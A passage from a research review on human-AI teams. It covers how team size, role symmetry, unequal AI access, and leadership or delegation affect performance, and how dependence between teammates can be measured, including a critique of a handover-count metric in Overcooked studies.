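| 6 GPT-4.1 agents | 0.511 | 0.558 | 0.271 |

Creativity was slightly lower in the larger teams, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.188 for people and p = 0.219 for GPT-4.1). Still, the results make a large benefit unlikely. For people, the rough 95% interval for the effect of doubling team size is −0.033 to +0.007. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because each team contributed several ideas.

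The overall scores do not show how differently team size affected people and AI. Teams of six GPT-4.1 agents produced ideas that were more novel but less useful than those from teams of three, and chance would not easily explain either difference. Among people, the larger teams' ideas were less novel and more useful, although these differences were less certain.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the effort of coordinating a larger team may cancel out the creative gains. For people, one plausible constraint is speaking time. With 12 minutes per problem, three people have four minutes each, while six have only two. But the researchers didn't measure what members could have produced alone, so nobody can calculate the process loss, which is how far a team falls short of its potential, for either size. Process loss could have grown even if the scores stayed the same, because a team of six has more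 people who might come up with the best idea.

The human comparison is also weaker than the AI one. The researchers set the number of AI agents and kept other conditions the same, but people formed their teams when they signed up, and the paper describes no random assignment to team sizes. People in groups of six may have differed from those in groups of three, for instance in how well they already knew one another.

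### More copies of an AI

In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) tested teams of three, five and seven AI agents with equal authority. The agents answered multiple-choice questions separately, discussed them for two to four rounds and then took a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the different numbers of rounds.

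| Agents | Common sense | Strategy | Social situations | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.7 | 63.7 | 54.7 | 41.0 |
| 5 | 72.7 | 64.6 | 54.2 | 38.0 |
| 7 | 68.5 | 64.7 | 54.9 | 42.2 |

Adding agents made little difference on most questions, and the effect had no consistent direction. If the agents' errors had been independent, adding agents should have clearly improved accuracy. For example, if each agent had a 70% chance of choosing the right answer, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three agents and 87% with seven. The most likely explanation is that agents running on the same model tend to get the same questions wrong.

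Muralidharan and colleagues also tested teams with a leader. Teams of seven scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower than teams of four, depending on the type of question. But the larger teams also had two managers between the leader and the other agents. This extra layer may have caused the drop, since instructions and answers had to pass through the managers.

All these agents used small open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the scores don't reflect what AI can do in late 2026. More recently, in NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, average accuracy peaked at 16 agents and then declined. Groups of 128 did no better than far smaller ones.

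New agents had a better chance to contribute in that task because each could bring information the group lacked. According to Thomson Reuters, each agent saw only a small piece of a country's flag and could discuss it with the others. It makes sense, then, that adding agents helped for longer than it did when every agent saw the same question. However, the number of possible pairs also rises from 120 with 16 agents to 8,128 with 128.

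None of this shows how large a mixed team should be. Unlike an AI-only team, a mixed team could add either a human or an AI, and that choice may matter more than the number of members. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the creativity gap between three people and three GPT-4.1 agents was about ten times as large as the gap between three and six people. The AI-only results also don't show whether people would speak less, check less or lose track of the discussion as more AIs joined.

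### Trust in pairs and trios

A larger team could also change how much people trust an AI teammate. *Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) found that people in two-member teams trusted a human teammate's competence and reliability more than an AI's, but found no reliable difference in three-member teams.

The teams chose features for a fitness app by text chat, and each member had some facts that the others lacked. In every mixed team, a person played the AI after taking a tutorial on writing the way people expect a chatbot to write. The equivalent person in the all-human teams took the same tutorial. The two kinds of team differed mainly in what the researchers told the members, so this is one of the few direct tests of how believing that a teammate is an AI affects a team.

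In the pairs, people rated their trust in a supposed AI's competence at 3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for a human. In the trios, the ratings were 3.93 for the AI and 3.95 for the human. Hedrih (2024) presented this contrast as an effect of team size in an article for the news site PsyPost, *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*.

The original paper doesn't support that headline. Georganta and Ulfert randomly assigned people to mixed or all-human teams, but not to pairs or trios. The 247 pairs and 106 trios came from two separate studies, which differed in several other ways:

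| | Pairs | Trios |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | One German university | The same university and a Dutch one |
| Basic pay | €9 | €12 |
| Length | About 1 hour | About 1.5 hours |
| Unique facts per member | 6 | 4 |
| Trust ratings used | One teammate's | Average of two teammates' |

Any of these differences could have affected trust. Members of the trios also held a smaller share of the facts, so each person depended on the others for more of them.

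Finding a reliable difference in one study but not in another also doesn't prove that the two studies differ. The gap in trust between humans and supposed AIs was 0.30 points in pairs and 0.02 in trios. The difference between those gaps is 0.28, with a rough 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.59, calculated from the published averages and spreads. That interval includes zero, so the gap may have been the same in pairs and trios.

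Emotional trust, such as feeling able to share a difficulty with a teammate, showed the opposite pattern. The gap was 0.11 points in pairs and 0.23 in trios, although neither was statistically significant. Georganta and Ulfert suggest that having more humans on the team may change how people see an AI member, but say this needs further study.

### Live experiments with mixed teams

Few experiments with live participants vary the size of mixed teams. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, adding an AI helped a lone professional about as much as adding a colleague, but that doesn't show whether a team that already has a human and an AI should add a third member.

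*From Dyads to Groups* (2026) randomly assigned live people to talk with two, three or four AI agents that offered emotional support. Each person then rated how effective the support was. The number of agents had no statistically significant effect on the ratings (p = 0.15) and explained only about 1.5% of their variation. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but a non-significant result alone can't establish that. Feeling supported is also quite different from solving a problem, where an extra agent might find an error or introduce one.

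*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) is closer to collaborative problem solving. Its participants played *Overcooked*, a game in which teammates prepare meals in a shared kitchen. Teams had either one human and one AI or two humans and one AI. Within each team size, people played on three kitchen layouts with three different AI partners. This design is well suited to comparing the partners, but with 30 participants in total, it could detect only a large effect of team size.

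Researchers often have good reasons to keep team size fixed. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) used two humans and one AI because a group of four might split into separate conversations or let some members contribute less. Every team in Yan and colleagues' experiment also had three members. Fixing the size avoids these problems in studies of the AI's behaviour, but they are among the effects that an experiment on team size would need to measure.

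Software is becoming less of an obstacle to these experiments. *Pairit* (2026) introduces a platform for live experiments in which any number of humans and AIs can chat and edit documents together. Researchers could use it to randomly assign people to HA, HHA, HAA and HHAA teams working on the same problem. Comparing HA with the two three-member teams would show whether it matters if a human or an AI joins, and comparing HA with HHAA would show the effect of doubling the team while keeping it half human.

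## Do mixed teams do better when members have the same role or different ones?

Teams with the same number of humans and AIs can have every member do every kind of task, or they can give members different roles, such as separate jobs or one member in charge. No experiment so far shows that either arrangement is better for mixed teams in general, mainly because researchers who change an AI's role have usually also changed what information it has or how much AI the team can use.

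### Three kinds of symmetry

Role symmetry covers whether members can perform the same actions, have equal authority to decide, and have equal access to tools. Suppose two humans and an AI play the tower defence game with a forecast of where enemies will break through a given layout. They could all be able to perform the same actions and have equal authority, but have unequal access to the forecast.

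| Version of the game | Same actions? | Same authority? | Same tools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can build every tower, vote on purchases and run the forecast | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only one player can build offence towers | No | Yes | Yes |
| One player has to approve every purchase | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only one player can run the forecast | Yes | Yes | No |

A study that describes its roles only as "equal" or "different" is ambiguous, because roles can match in some respects and differ in others. In Ju and Aral's mixed pairs, for instance, the partners had almost the same actions available but unequal authority, because only the person could submit an ad.

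One kind of inequality between players can lead to another. If only one player has the forecast, that player may end up deciding where the towers go, even if everyone has a vote. The others also come to depend on the information in the forecast.

Teammates who play by the same rules may still do different work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), which presents software for running experiments with people and AI agents, includes a study in which people played *Overcooked* with an AI partner. People tended to deliver the finished dishes and leave the AI to put onions in the pot. This division of labour did not visibly change the team's score, so researchers would have to look at each player's actions to detect it.

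### The case for each arrangement

Different roles let a team use its members' different strengths and avoid duplicating work. When members have the same role, they can check each other's work and take over if somebody drops out. An invented example shows when each arrangement should work better.

Suppose a level of the tower game has two parts, layout and timing, and the team wins only if it gets both right. The human gets the layout right 90% of the time and the timing 60% of the time. The AI's figures are reversed, and all attempts are independent.

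| How the team works | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Each member does the part they are better at | 81% |
| Each member does the part they are worse at | 36% |
| Both members attempt both parts and always recognise a right answer | 92% |
| Both members attempt both parts and pick one answer at random | 56% |

The first two figures are 0.9 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.6. In the third row, the chance that at least one member gets a given part right is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 96%, and 0.96 × 0.96 is 92%. In the last row, the chance of picking a right answer is 75% for each part, and 0.75 × 0.75 is 56%.

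Different roles help if members have different strengths and the team knows those strengths before it divides the work. Teams whose members have the same role can do even better, but only if members can tell a right answer from a wrong one, have time to do everything twice, and make different mistakes, because two members who share a misconception can't correct each other.

If both members had a 75% chance of getting each part right, the team would have a 56% chance of success by specialising, no matter who did which part, and an 88% chance with perfect checking. Specialising would then save effort without making the team more accurate than either member working alone.

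An AI's strengths are hard to know in advance. Ju and Aral's results differed for text and images, which suggests giving the AI the writing and the person the images, but their experiment didn't test that division, and it might not suit a newer model. AI can also reduce the differences that make separate roles useful. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, the field experiment at Procter & Gamble, professionals using AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background.

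Giving one member authority over the others lets a team settle disagreements quickly, which matters more when time is short. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that a hierarchy benefits both partners when each has a stake in the outcome and suits their role. An AI may suit its role, but it's much less clear that it has a stake in any outcome.

A leader who corrects other people's work also needs to be able to judge it. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), a flat team and a hierarchical team, both made up entirely of AI agents, each wrote one business report about each of 43 laptops. The hierarchical team had a manager who could send work back for revision.

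The flat teams' reports scored higher for usefulness (by 0.42 standard deviations) and for clarity (by 0.34), and the researchers traced the difference to the revisions. They conclude that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and lowers it when the manager can only offer feedback. This conclusion fits the invented example, where checking helped only if members could recognise a right answer. A human who must approve an AI's work may also be unable to verify it, but these teams had no humans.

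### Giving the AI a different job

Few studies of mixed teams give members equal roles. Most of the studies Hughes and Habli reviewed either had an AI assist a human or had three or more members work closely together in different roles. The more informative experiments compare several roles for the AI.

Team researchers distinguish taskwork, which is work on the problem itself, from teamwork, which is helping the members work together. Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, compared AI teammates that did taskwork, teamwork or both. The experiment had 149 people in 63 teams, each with two or three humans, who met by video call for three rounds. In each round, they spent ten minutes ranking items by how useful they would be for survival and ten minutes thinking of unusual uses for an object.

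The teams did the first round without an AI, and a teammate called Vero joined them for the other two. Vero was a research assistant reading from a script behind an animated background, but 93% of participants thought it was most likely a technology. The taskwork script contained facts about the items, preferred rankings and creative ideas. The teamwork script contained encouragement, such as a reminder that everyone should share their ideas. A third script combined the two.

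The three groups performed about equally well before Vero joined. Afterwards, teams with the teamwork-only Vero scored significantly lower than the others in both rounds. The published test statistics imply that Vero's role accounted for about a quarter of the variation in overall team scores and more than 40% of the variation in survival scores.

That is a large effect, but it may have little to do with roles. The teamwork-only Vero had no information about the tasks, so those teams also lacked a source of knowledge. A human teammate who offered encouragement but knew nothing about the items might have been just as unhelpful.

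The comparison between the taskwork and combined scripts is fairer, because both gave Vero the same task information. Larson reports that adding a teamwork role to the taskwork script made no significant difference to team performance, although the combined Vero also talked more. Larson attributes the poorer results of the teamwork-only teams to the missing taskwork, not to the teamwork itself.

*Human-AI teams* (Suschevskiy, 2024) used the same three roles and added a fourth, "naturalistic" version. The experiment measured how teammates perceived one another in 99 teams with 250 human members. When the AI had a teamwork role, people rated it as less effective and their human teammates as more effective. One possible reason is that people looked more capable next to an AI that contributed little to the task. Because the roles match Larson's so closely, the two studies may share some data,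 and it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence.

An AI with a teamwork role has a different job from its human teammates, while an AI that contributes ideas has nearly the same one. *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles* (Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues, 2026) compared these two roles using generative AI. Six teams of four company employees sat together and solved digital escape rooms. Each room had a 20-minute limit and three linked puzzles spread across two screens.

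Every team played once with an AI peer called Ava, once with an AI facilitator called Fiona and once without AI, and the researchers balanced the order. Every three minutes, Ava offered ideas based on the puzzle and the team's conversation, and people could also ask it questions. Fiona summarised the discussion, reminded people of the time and suggested ways to divide the work. The researchers had checked that models such as GPT-4.1 and o3 produced useful ideas for these puzzles but no complete answers, so neither agent could simply give a team the solution.

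Teams soon began to ignore Fiona, whose summaries often repeated what they had said a few minutes earlier. Opinions of Ava varied much more. One participant said most of the team's solutions came from Ava's hints, while another found Ava distracting because it suggested something unrelated to the team's current puzzle.

Ava also changed the humans' roles. Teams that had been dividing up the puzzles began solving them together so they could use its ideas. But some people talked less to their human teammates because they were chatting with Ava. One described Ava as a fifth person "that you interact with kind of alone."

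These findings come from interviews and are preliminary. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report how many puzzles the teams solved in each condition, and six teams would be too few to detect anything but a very large difference. As in Larson's experiment, the AI with the more popular role also had more to contribute. Ava worked from the puzzle itself, while Fiona mostly repeated what the team already knew.

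### Roles that nobody assigned

An AI given no special role can still take one on. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) studied 179 undergraduates in 37 teams of three people and 37 teams of two people and an AI based on GPT-4. Each team had 20 minutes in a text chat to rank 15 items for surviving on the moon or in a remote, cold place. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of team and told the AI only to collaborate, share its insights and be friendly.

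The AI sent about as many messages as the humans, but its messages were more repetitive and nearly three times as long, despite an instruction to keep them short. It often proposed how to tackle the problem, set priorities and pressed its teammates to agree. After one team finished, a student wrote "fire", meaning that they had done well, but the AI took the word literally and explained that fire can't burn on the moon.

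Choi and colleagues conclude that the AI led the thinking while the humans took on more social roles. Words about social matters made up 12.6% of people's messages in mixed teams, on average, compared with 9.6% in all-human teams. In some chats, people also deferred to the AI's judgement and treated it as a secretary, asking it to repeat the list or say which items were left.

The researchers also scored, from 0 to 100, how much each team member's language resembled that of someone with status or in a position to lead. The AI averaged 76, but people in mixed teams scored 47, compared with 40 for people in all-human teams. That isn't what one would expect if the AI had simply pushed its human teammates into a supporting role.

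The differences in word use are also less certain than they appear. The tests used more than 2,600 observations from only 216 speakers, so they seem to have treated many messages from the same speaker as independent. The study measured how teams talked, but not how well they ranked the items. A talkative AI that organises the discussion might improve the ranking if it knows the right answer, or worsen it if it doesn't.

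Researchers studying role symmetry need to measure the roles members actually take on. Even when the instructions give every member the same actions, authority and tools, one of them can clearly be organising the others ten minutes later.

### When only one member can use AI

The strongest result in favour of unequal roles comes from a study that gave some pairs unequal access to AI. Han and Ren (2025), in *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity*, randomly formed 60 pairs from 120 students at a Chinese university. Each pair wrote a press release for an electric bicycle without AI, then another for augmented-reality glasses. For the second, one randomly chosen member could use Moonshot's chatbot Kimi in 40 of the pairs, and both members could in the other 20. Marketing professionals who didn't know which pairs had used AI graded the texts from 1 to 7.

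| Access to AI | Average grade | Average time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither member (first task) | 4.98 | 30.5 |
| One member | 5.65 | 10.0 |
| Both members | 5.25 | 15.2 |

Pairs in which one member had access wrote better texts and finished sooner than pairs in which both had access. The 95% intervals are roughly 0.1 to 0.7 points for the difference in grades and 2 to 8 minutes for the difference in time. They were calculated from the published standard errors, which the paper labels as standard deviations. The two groups had performed almost identically on the first task, so it's unlikely that one group just had better writers.

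The comparison with no AI is weaker because every pair did the task without AI first, and with a different product. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, or from the glasses being easier to write about, though practice alone is unlikely to have cut the time by half or more.

Han and Ren attribute the better texts to cognitive diversity, meaning that the two members brought different information and perspectives to the task. They estimated this from the transcripts by turning everything each member said into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called a vector. The score for members *i* and *j* is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

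*d*(*Wᵢ*, *Wⱼ*) = 1 − cos(*Wᵢ*, *Wⱼ*)

When both members talk about the same things in the same way, the angle is close to zero and so is the score. The average score was 0.61 without AI, 0.63 when one member had access and 0.51 when both did. Giving one partner the chatbot hardly changed how differently the two talked. They talked more alike when both had it, perhaps because they were reading similar AI-written text.

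Pairs with unequal access also disagreed more than pairs with full access, and one member asked a larger share of the questions. Han and Ren's statistical model links the disagreement to greater diversity and better texts, and the one-sided questioning to faster work. But they randomised only access to the chatbot, so a pair might have disagreed more, or asked fewer questions on both sides, for reasons that also affected the text. The diversity score is also limited because someone who reads out AI-written sentences will sound different from a partner who doesn't, even if they agree completely.

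A simpler explanation is that two people with a chatbot each may produce two drafts and then have to merge them, while a pair with one chatbot has a single draft to improve. The experiment can't rule this out, because the pairs with full access had both equal access and twice as many chatbots. Researchers could test this explanation by adding pairs who share one chatbot on a single screen. If these pairs did as well as the pairs with unequal access, the benefit would come from having only one chatbot, not from the inequality.

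The AI in this experiment was also more of a tool than a teammate. The students talked face to face, and the chatbot answered only when someone typed a question. It couldn't follow the discussion, volunteer an idea or object to a bad one. The result is therefore about how two humans should share a tool, and is weak evidence about whether an AI teammate should have the same role as its human partners.

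### Who should lead?

Few experiments have compared humans and AIs in charge of the same task. The clearest comparison involves delegation, where one member decides who handles each piece of work. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, first circulated in 2019, using classification tasks and an AI that was better at them than people were. People and the AI together could beat the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to pass to a human, but not when humans chose which cases to pass to the AI.

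A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), attributes the difference to how well each side could judge its own ability. People found it hard to tell when the AI would do better than they would, while the AI's uncertainty was a good guide to which cases it should hand over.

That advantage depends on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. A classifier can produce a well-calibrated probability for each image or document, but a language model that expresses the same confidence in every answer would delegate poorly. Sorting separate cases is also much simpler than leading a discussion, since each case needs only one member.

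*Human Tool* (2026) tested AI leadership on more open-ended work. An AI agent broke the task into steps, tracked progress and called on a person when it needed human judgement. On both a planning task and a creative writing task, this produced better results than a baseline in which people did more of the coordinating themselves. In the writing task, average quality, as scored by a language model, rose from 58.6 to 68.4, and people reported less mental effort.

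The test was small, as the reported statistics for the writing task imply about 16 participants. The AI-led version also divided the task into clear steps, which participants gave as a reason for the better results. A person following the same steps might have led just as well, so the benefit may have come from the steps rather than from who was in charge.

Other studies address narrower questions about leadership. In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) randomly assigned teams of three a human or AI manager, presented as male, female or without a gender. The manager picked the best performer, and the study examined how team members perceived the manager. This helps us understand whether people accept an AI's authority, but the manager judged the work afterwards and didn't help the team solve the problem.

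In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025), people led groups of AI agents in solving problems, and also led human groups to which the researchers repeatedly assigned them at random. Those who got good results from AI agents also tended to improve the performance of human groups. Successful leaders of both kinds of group asked more questions and had more back-and-forth conversations. Leading AI teammates may require many of the same skills as leading people, at least when the AIs are conversational.

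A manager also has to decide what the team should aim for. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), people and 21 language models acted as managers, assigning each project to a human or an AI worker. They knew how accurate each worker was likely to be and how much the human would enjoy the project. Two managers with the same information can make different choices only because one cares more about enjoyment. The team's score would not show whether the lower-scoring manager had made a mistake or chosen a different goal.

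### Role effects and skill effects

None of these experiments varied role symmetry in a mixed team while holding its members' knowledge and abilities constant, so an apparent effect of roles may actually be an effect of skill.

Han and Ren came closest for tools, because they randomly chose which student could use the chatbot, but the total amount of AI also changed. For authority, the delegation experiments came closest. Researchers could swap who delegated without changing how well the human or the AI could classify, but the human and the AI weren't equally good at delegating. This problem is hard to avoid because leading takes skill. Even if a human and an AI are equally good at building towers, one may be much better at deciding who should build them.

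Simulations can hold skill constant more easily because the same model can play every member, as in Kotalwar and colleagues' experiment. Preassigned approvals alone made no reliable difference to the scores in that experiment, but real people may respond differently to having or losing authority.

Randomly assigning roles to live participants can at least stop the most capable or confident people from choosing to lead. A registered trial, *Ability, Calibration, and Leadership in AI-Augmented Teams*, includes teams with and without leaders and compares leaders who put themselves forward with those chosen at random. This could help separate the effect of having a leader from the abilities of people who want to lead, although the AI in this trial assists the team and doesn't lead it.

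## How can dependence between teammates be measured?

Teammates can rely on each other far more or far less than their task requires. Designed dependence is how much the task's rules require them to rely on each other, and researchers can often work it out before anyone plays. Observed dependence is how much the members' actions show them relying on each other. Questionnaires measure how much people feel that they and their teammates need each other.

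### What the task requires

*A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning* (Zhang and Kambhampati, 2014) gives a precise test for designed dependence. A task requires cooperation if the team can complete it but no member could complete it alone. The paper also defines the smallest number of members who could complete the task, which matters for teams of three or more. In the tower game with fast enemies, one offence player and one support player might be enough to win. The level would then require cooperation, but a team of three could still win while its second support player did nothing.

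Having different abilities is the most obvious reason for teammates to need each other. For example, a parcel going from one city to an address in another may need both a plane and a truck. But different abilities don't always create dependence, since a parcel that stays within one city needs only the truck.

Required interdependence can also occur when teammates have identical abilities and symmetrical roles. Suppose two identical trucks start at the same depot with parcels for two places, each reached by a one-way road. Neither truck can return after its first delivery, so both are needed to finish the job.

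Zhang and Kambhampati prove that no fast method is likely to determine, for every possible task, whether it requires more than one player. In a small game, researchers can often check whether each player could win alone. They also need to specify what counts as winning and the time limit, because a job that one person could finish in an hour may require two people to finish in 30 minutes.

### How a high score can hide a lack of cooperation

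Much of the research on observed dependence uses *Overcooked*. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for testing AI partners. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns 20 points, which the players share.

Two of the kitchens differ in whether the players need each other. In Forced Coordination, one player can reach the onions and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the serving area, so neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, both players can walk around a central counter, so they can pass onions across it or carry them around.

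In the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit, teammates can pass onions across the counter, work separately, or leave one player to serve all the soup while the other stands still. The shared score doesn't distinguish between these teams. Carroll and colleagues used the score as a proxy for coordination, which is much safer in the Forced Coordination layout, where neither player can make and serve a soup alone.

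Teammates in the Counter Circuit kitchen can serve some soup without cooperating, but a perfect score requires passing onions over the counter, according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024). Interdependence in the same kitchen can therefore be optional or required, depending on the score the team is aiming for.

A capable AI makes the score even less informative. In the *Overcooked* study from *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, human pairs improved over successive rounds as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs' scores stayed flat. The AI could do most of the task alone, which may have hidden any improvement in the human's play.

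### Counting useful handovers

*Who Is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measures observed dependence from a record of the game. It describes each action by its preconditions (the facts that must be true before a player can take it) and its effects (the facts it makes true). The notation comes from STRIPS, a 1971 system for automated planning.

Two actions are interdependent if an action by one player, the giver, supplies what a later action by the other player, the receiver, needs:

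add(giver's action at time *t*) ⊆ pre(receiver's action at time *t* + *k*)

Here "add" is the set of facts that the giver's action makes true, and "pre" is the set of facts that the receiver's action requires. The following trace shows a human passing an onion to an AI.

| Step | Player | Action | Preconditions | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Takes an onion from the dispenser | Human's hands are empty | Human holds the onion |
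| 2 | Human | Puts it on the counter | Human holds the onion, counter is empty | Onion is on the counter |
| 3 | AI | Picks it up | Onion is on the counter, AI's hands are empty | AI holds the onion |
| 4 | AI | Puts it in the pot | AI holds the onion, pot has room | Onion is in the pot |

Step 2 puts the onion on the counter, and step 3 requires it to be there, so these two actions are interdependent. Step 1 makes step 2 possible, and step 3 makes step 4 possible, but the same player takes both actions in each of those pairs, so they don't count as interdependent.

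An interdependence is constructive if it meets two conditions. First, the object must become part of the goal, which here means the onion ends up in a soup the team serves. Second, the object must not go in a loop, so the giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before. If the team serves the soup, the onion in this trace meets both conditions and the team's count goes up by one.

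Now suppose the AI picks up the onion but puts it back on the counter. The human takes it again, carries it to the pot and later serves the soup.

| Handover | Does the onion reach a served soup? | Is there a loop? | Constructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to AI | Yes | Yes, the human gets the same onion back | No |
| AI to human | Yes | Yes, the human had already held it | No |

This team made two handovers and served the same soup, but its constructive count is zero because the AI's detour contributed nothing. The human could have carried the onion straight to the pot.

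Taken literally, the formula is too strict, because it requires every effect of the giver's action to be a precondition of the receiver's. For example, putting an onion down also empties the human's hands, but the AI's action doesn't require the human's hands to be empty. The published procedure avoids this problem by checking for any match between one player's effects and the other's preconditions.

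### What happened when people played with AI

Biswas and colleagues tested four kinds of AI agent introduced between 2021 and 2023 (COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP). The agents, none of which was a language model, learned the game by trial and error with simulated partners. In the main study, 31 university students each played 16 rounds with various versions of the agents.

The table shows the average results. The last column is a calculation from the published averages, assuming the usual 20 points per soup.

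| Kitchen | AI partner | Points | Constructive handovers | Handovers per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit (optional) | COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 |
| | MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| | HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 |
| | FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| Forced Coordination (required) | COLE | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| | MEP | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| | HSP | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| | FCP | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

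In Forced Coordination, teams with more constructive handovers also scored more points (r = 0.81). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable guide to cooperation when a task requires it. This is true, but largely because every soup in this kitchen requires four handovers, as three onions and a dish must cross the counter. The averages match that ratio almost exactly, so counting handovers is nearly the same as counting soups.

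In Counter Circuit, the score was a poor guide to how much the players cooperated, as the correlation between the two was only 0.19. A team that passed every onion across the counter would make three handovers per soup, but these teams averaged fewer than one. Teams with COLE scored the most points, yet they made about three unproductive handovers for every constructive one.

The researchers also counted how often the AIs failed to use what their human partners put on the counter. This happened 70% to 98% of the time in Counter Circuit, depending on the agent, and 37% to 41% of the time in Forced Coordination. They describe these cases as rejected attempts to cooperate, but some may not have been meant that way, since a person may put an onion down just to free their hands.

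A test with a scripted partner avoids that problem. In Counter Circuit, the scripted partner kept putting onions on the counter for the AI to cook. COLE ignored 89% of these offers and averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, compared with 4.4 when both players followed the plan. HSP and FCP ignored every offer and scored no points. This is good evidence that these agents adapted poorly to a cooperative partner.

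It's less clear that the AI caused the low counts with human partners, because the study did not report the same measure for pairs of humans. Two students might also have preferred to carry their own onions. The results show that these mixed teams cooperated little, but not whether they cooperated less than all-human teams would have.

The results from the simulated games call for more caution. When COLE played Forced Coordination with a copy of itself, it reportedly scored 200 points with about 30 constructive handovers. At 20 points per soup, that score means ten soups, which should have taken 40 handovers. The scores and counts may come from different runs, or one of them may be wrong.

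### Is more dependence better?

*Certifying cooperation* (2026) points out that a low count can mean either that cooperation was unnecessary or that the team failed to cooperate when it should have. To tell these apart, the paper proposes checking the task as well as the record of play, to see whether some winning sequence of actions contains a given kind of cooperation and whether every winning sequence does. A pair with no handovers has failed in Forced Coordination, but in Counter Circuit it may have found it easier to work separately.

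A high count isn't necessarily a good sign, either. Biswas and colleagues retrained three of the agents with a bonus for constructive handovers:

*r*(modified) = *r*(task) + 0.3 × *r*(teaming)

Here *r*(task) is the game's usual reward and *r*(teaming) is based on the number of constructive handovers. The retrained agents made more of these handovers, while their task performance stayed about the same. The researchers see this as a way to teach cooperation without hurting performance, but the extra cooperation did not visibly help the team either. It might still help with new human partners, which these preliminary tests didn't measure.

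Rewarding the count could also encourage pointless handovers. The rule against loops stops two players from passing the same onion back and forth, but a player could still hand over an onion they could have delivered faster themselves. Researchers therefore need a baseline to tell whether cooperation was useful.

### What the count leaves out

The metric depends on how researchers describe the task. Suppose one player puts two onions in the pot and the other adds the third. Both contributed to the same soup, but whether this counts depends on which facts the researchers list as effects and preconditions, so two research teams could get different totals for the same game.

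The rule would also reject some useful help because it looks like a loop. Biswas and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue task in which a nurse gives a medical kit to a teammate to free up their hands, then takes it back and treats a victim. Biswas and colleagues suggest labelling the kit as "passed temporarily" so that its state has changed, but researchers then have to decide which temporary transfers are helpful.

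Talk is harder to include because no object changes hands. In the tower game, for example, a player may save the base by warning a teammate that enemies are about to attack an undefended path. The search-and-rescue example shows one way to include information, by treating "victim's location known" as a fact that a firefighter makes true and a nurse needs. Researchers could treat chat messages in the same way, but they would have to work out what information each message conveyed and whether the recipient already knew it.

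Players can also communicate through their actions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) includes kitchens in which players have different information, and one player can signal which recipe to make by choosing a particular ingredient. A record of handovers would not include this signal. Biswas and colleagues set out to capture only sequential and reciprocal dependence, not the other two patterns described earlier, pooled work and a whole team solving a problem together.

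Their formal definitions and experiments also cover only two players. With three players, a single total could hide who hands objects to whom. Suppose two teams each make 12 constructive handovers. In one, every member gives two objects to each teammate. In the other, two members make all 12 handovers between themselves.

Griffin, Somaraju and colleagues, in *Evaluating Interdependence in Workgroups*, suggest drawing dependence as a network, with arrows between members who depend on each other. A team of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1) possible arrows, or six for a team of three. The team that shares its handovers evenly has all six, while the other team has at most two. Dividing the number of arrows by the number possible gives the first team a score of 1 and the second at most 0.33. This makes teams of different sizes easier to compare, as long as researchers use the same rule for drawing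 an arrow.

### Asking people about their teammates

Questionnaires can cover help that a game's record doesn't show, but Griffin and colleagues found that questionnaires on interdependence measure many different things under that name. One item asks whether other jobs can go ahead before the respondent's job is done. Another asks whether the respondent needs information and advice from teammates, and a third asks whether the respondent benefits when teammates excel.

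*Structural interdependence in teams* (2015), a meta-analysis, sorts the many definitions of interdependence into two main types. Task interdependence means that teammates need each other to do the work, and outcome interdependence means that they share the results. A questionnaire should measure the two separately because one can occur without the other. In *Overcooked*, for example, players always share the points, so their outcomes depend on each other even if they never pass each other ingredients.

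Biswas and colleagues asked people to rate their AI partners from 1 to 5 after each round. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the average rating was 3.33 for whether the partner responded to their attempts to work together and 3.31 for whether the partner tried to work with them. Both averages were slightly but reliably above the neutral 3, although the tests seem to have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent. People therefore perceived a little cooperation, even though the AIs ignored most of what people put on the counter.

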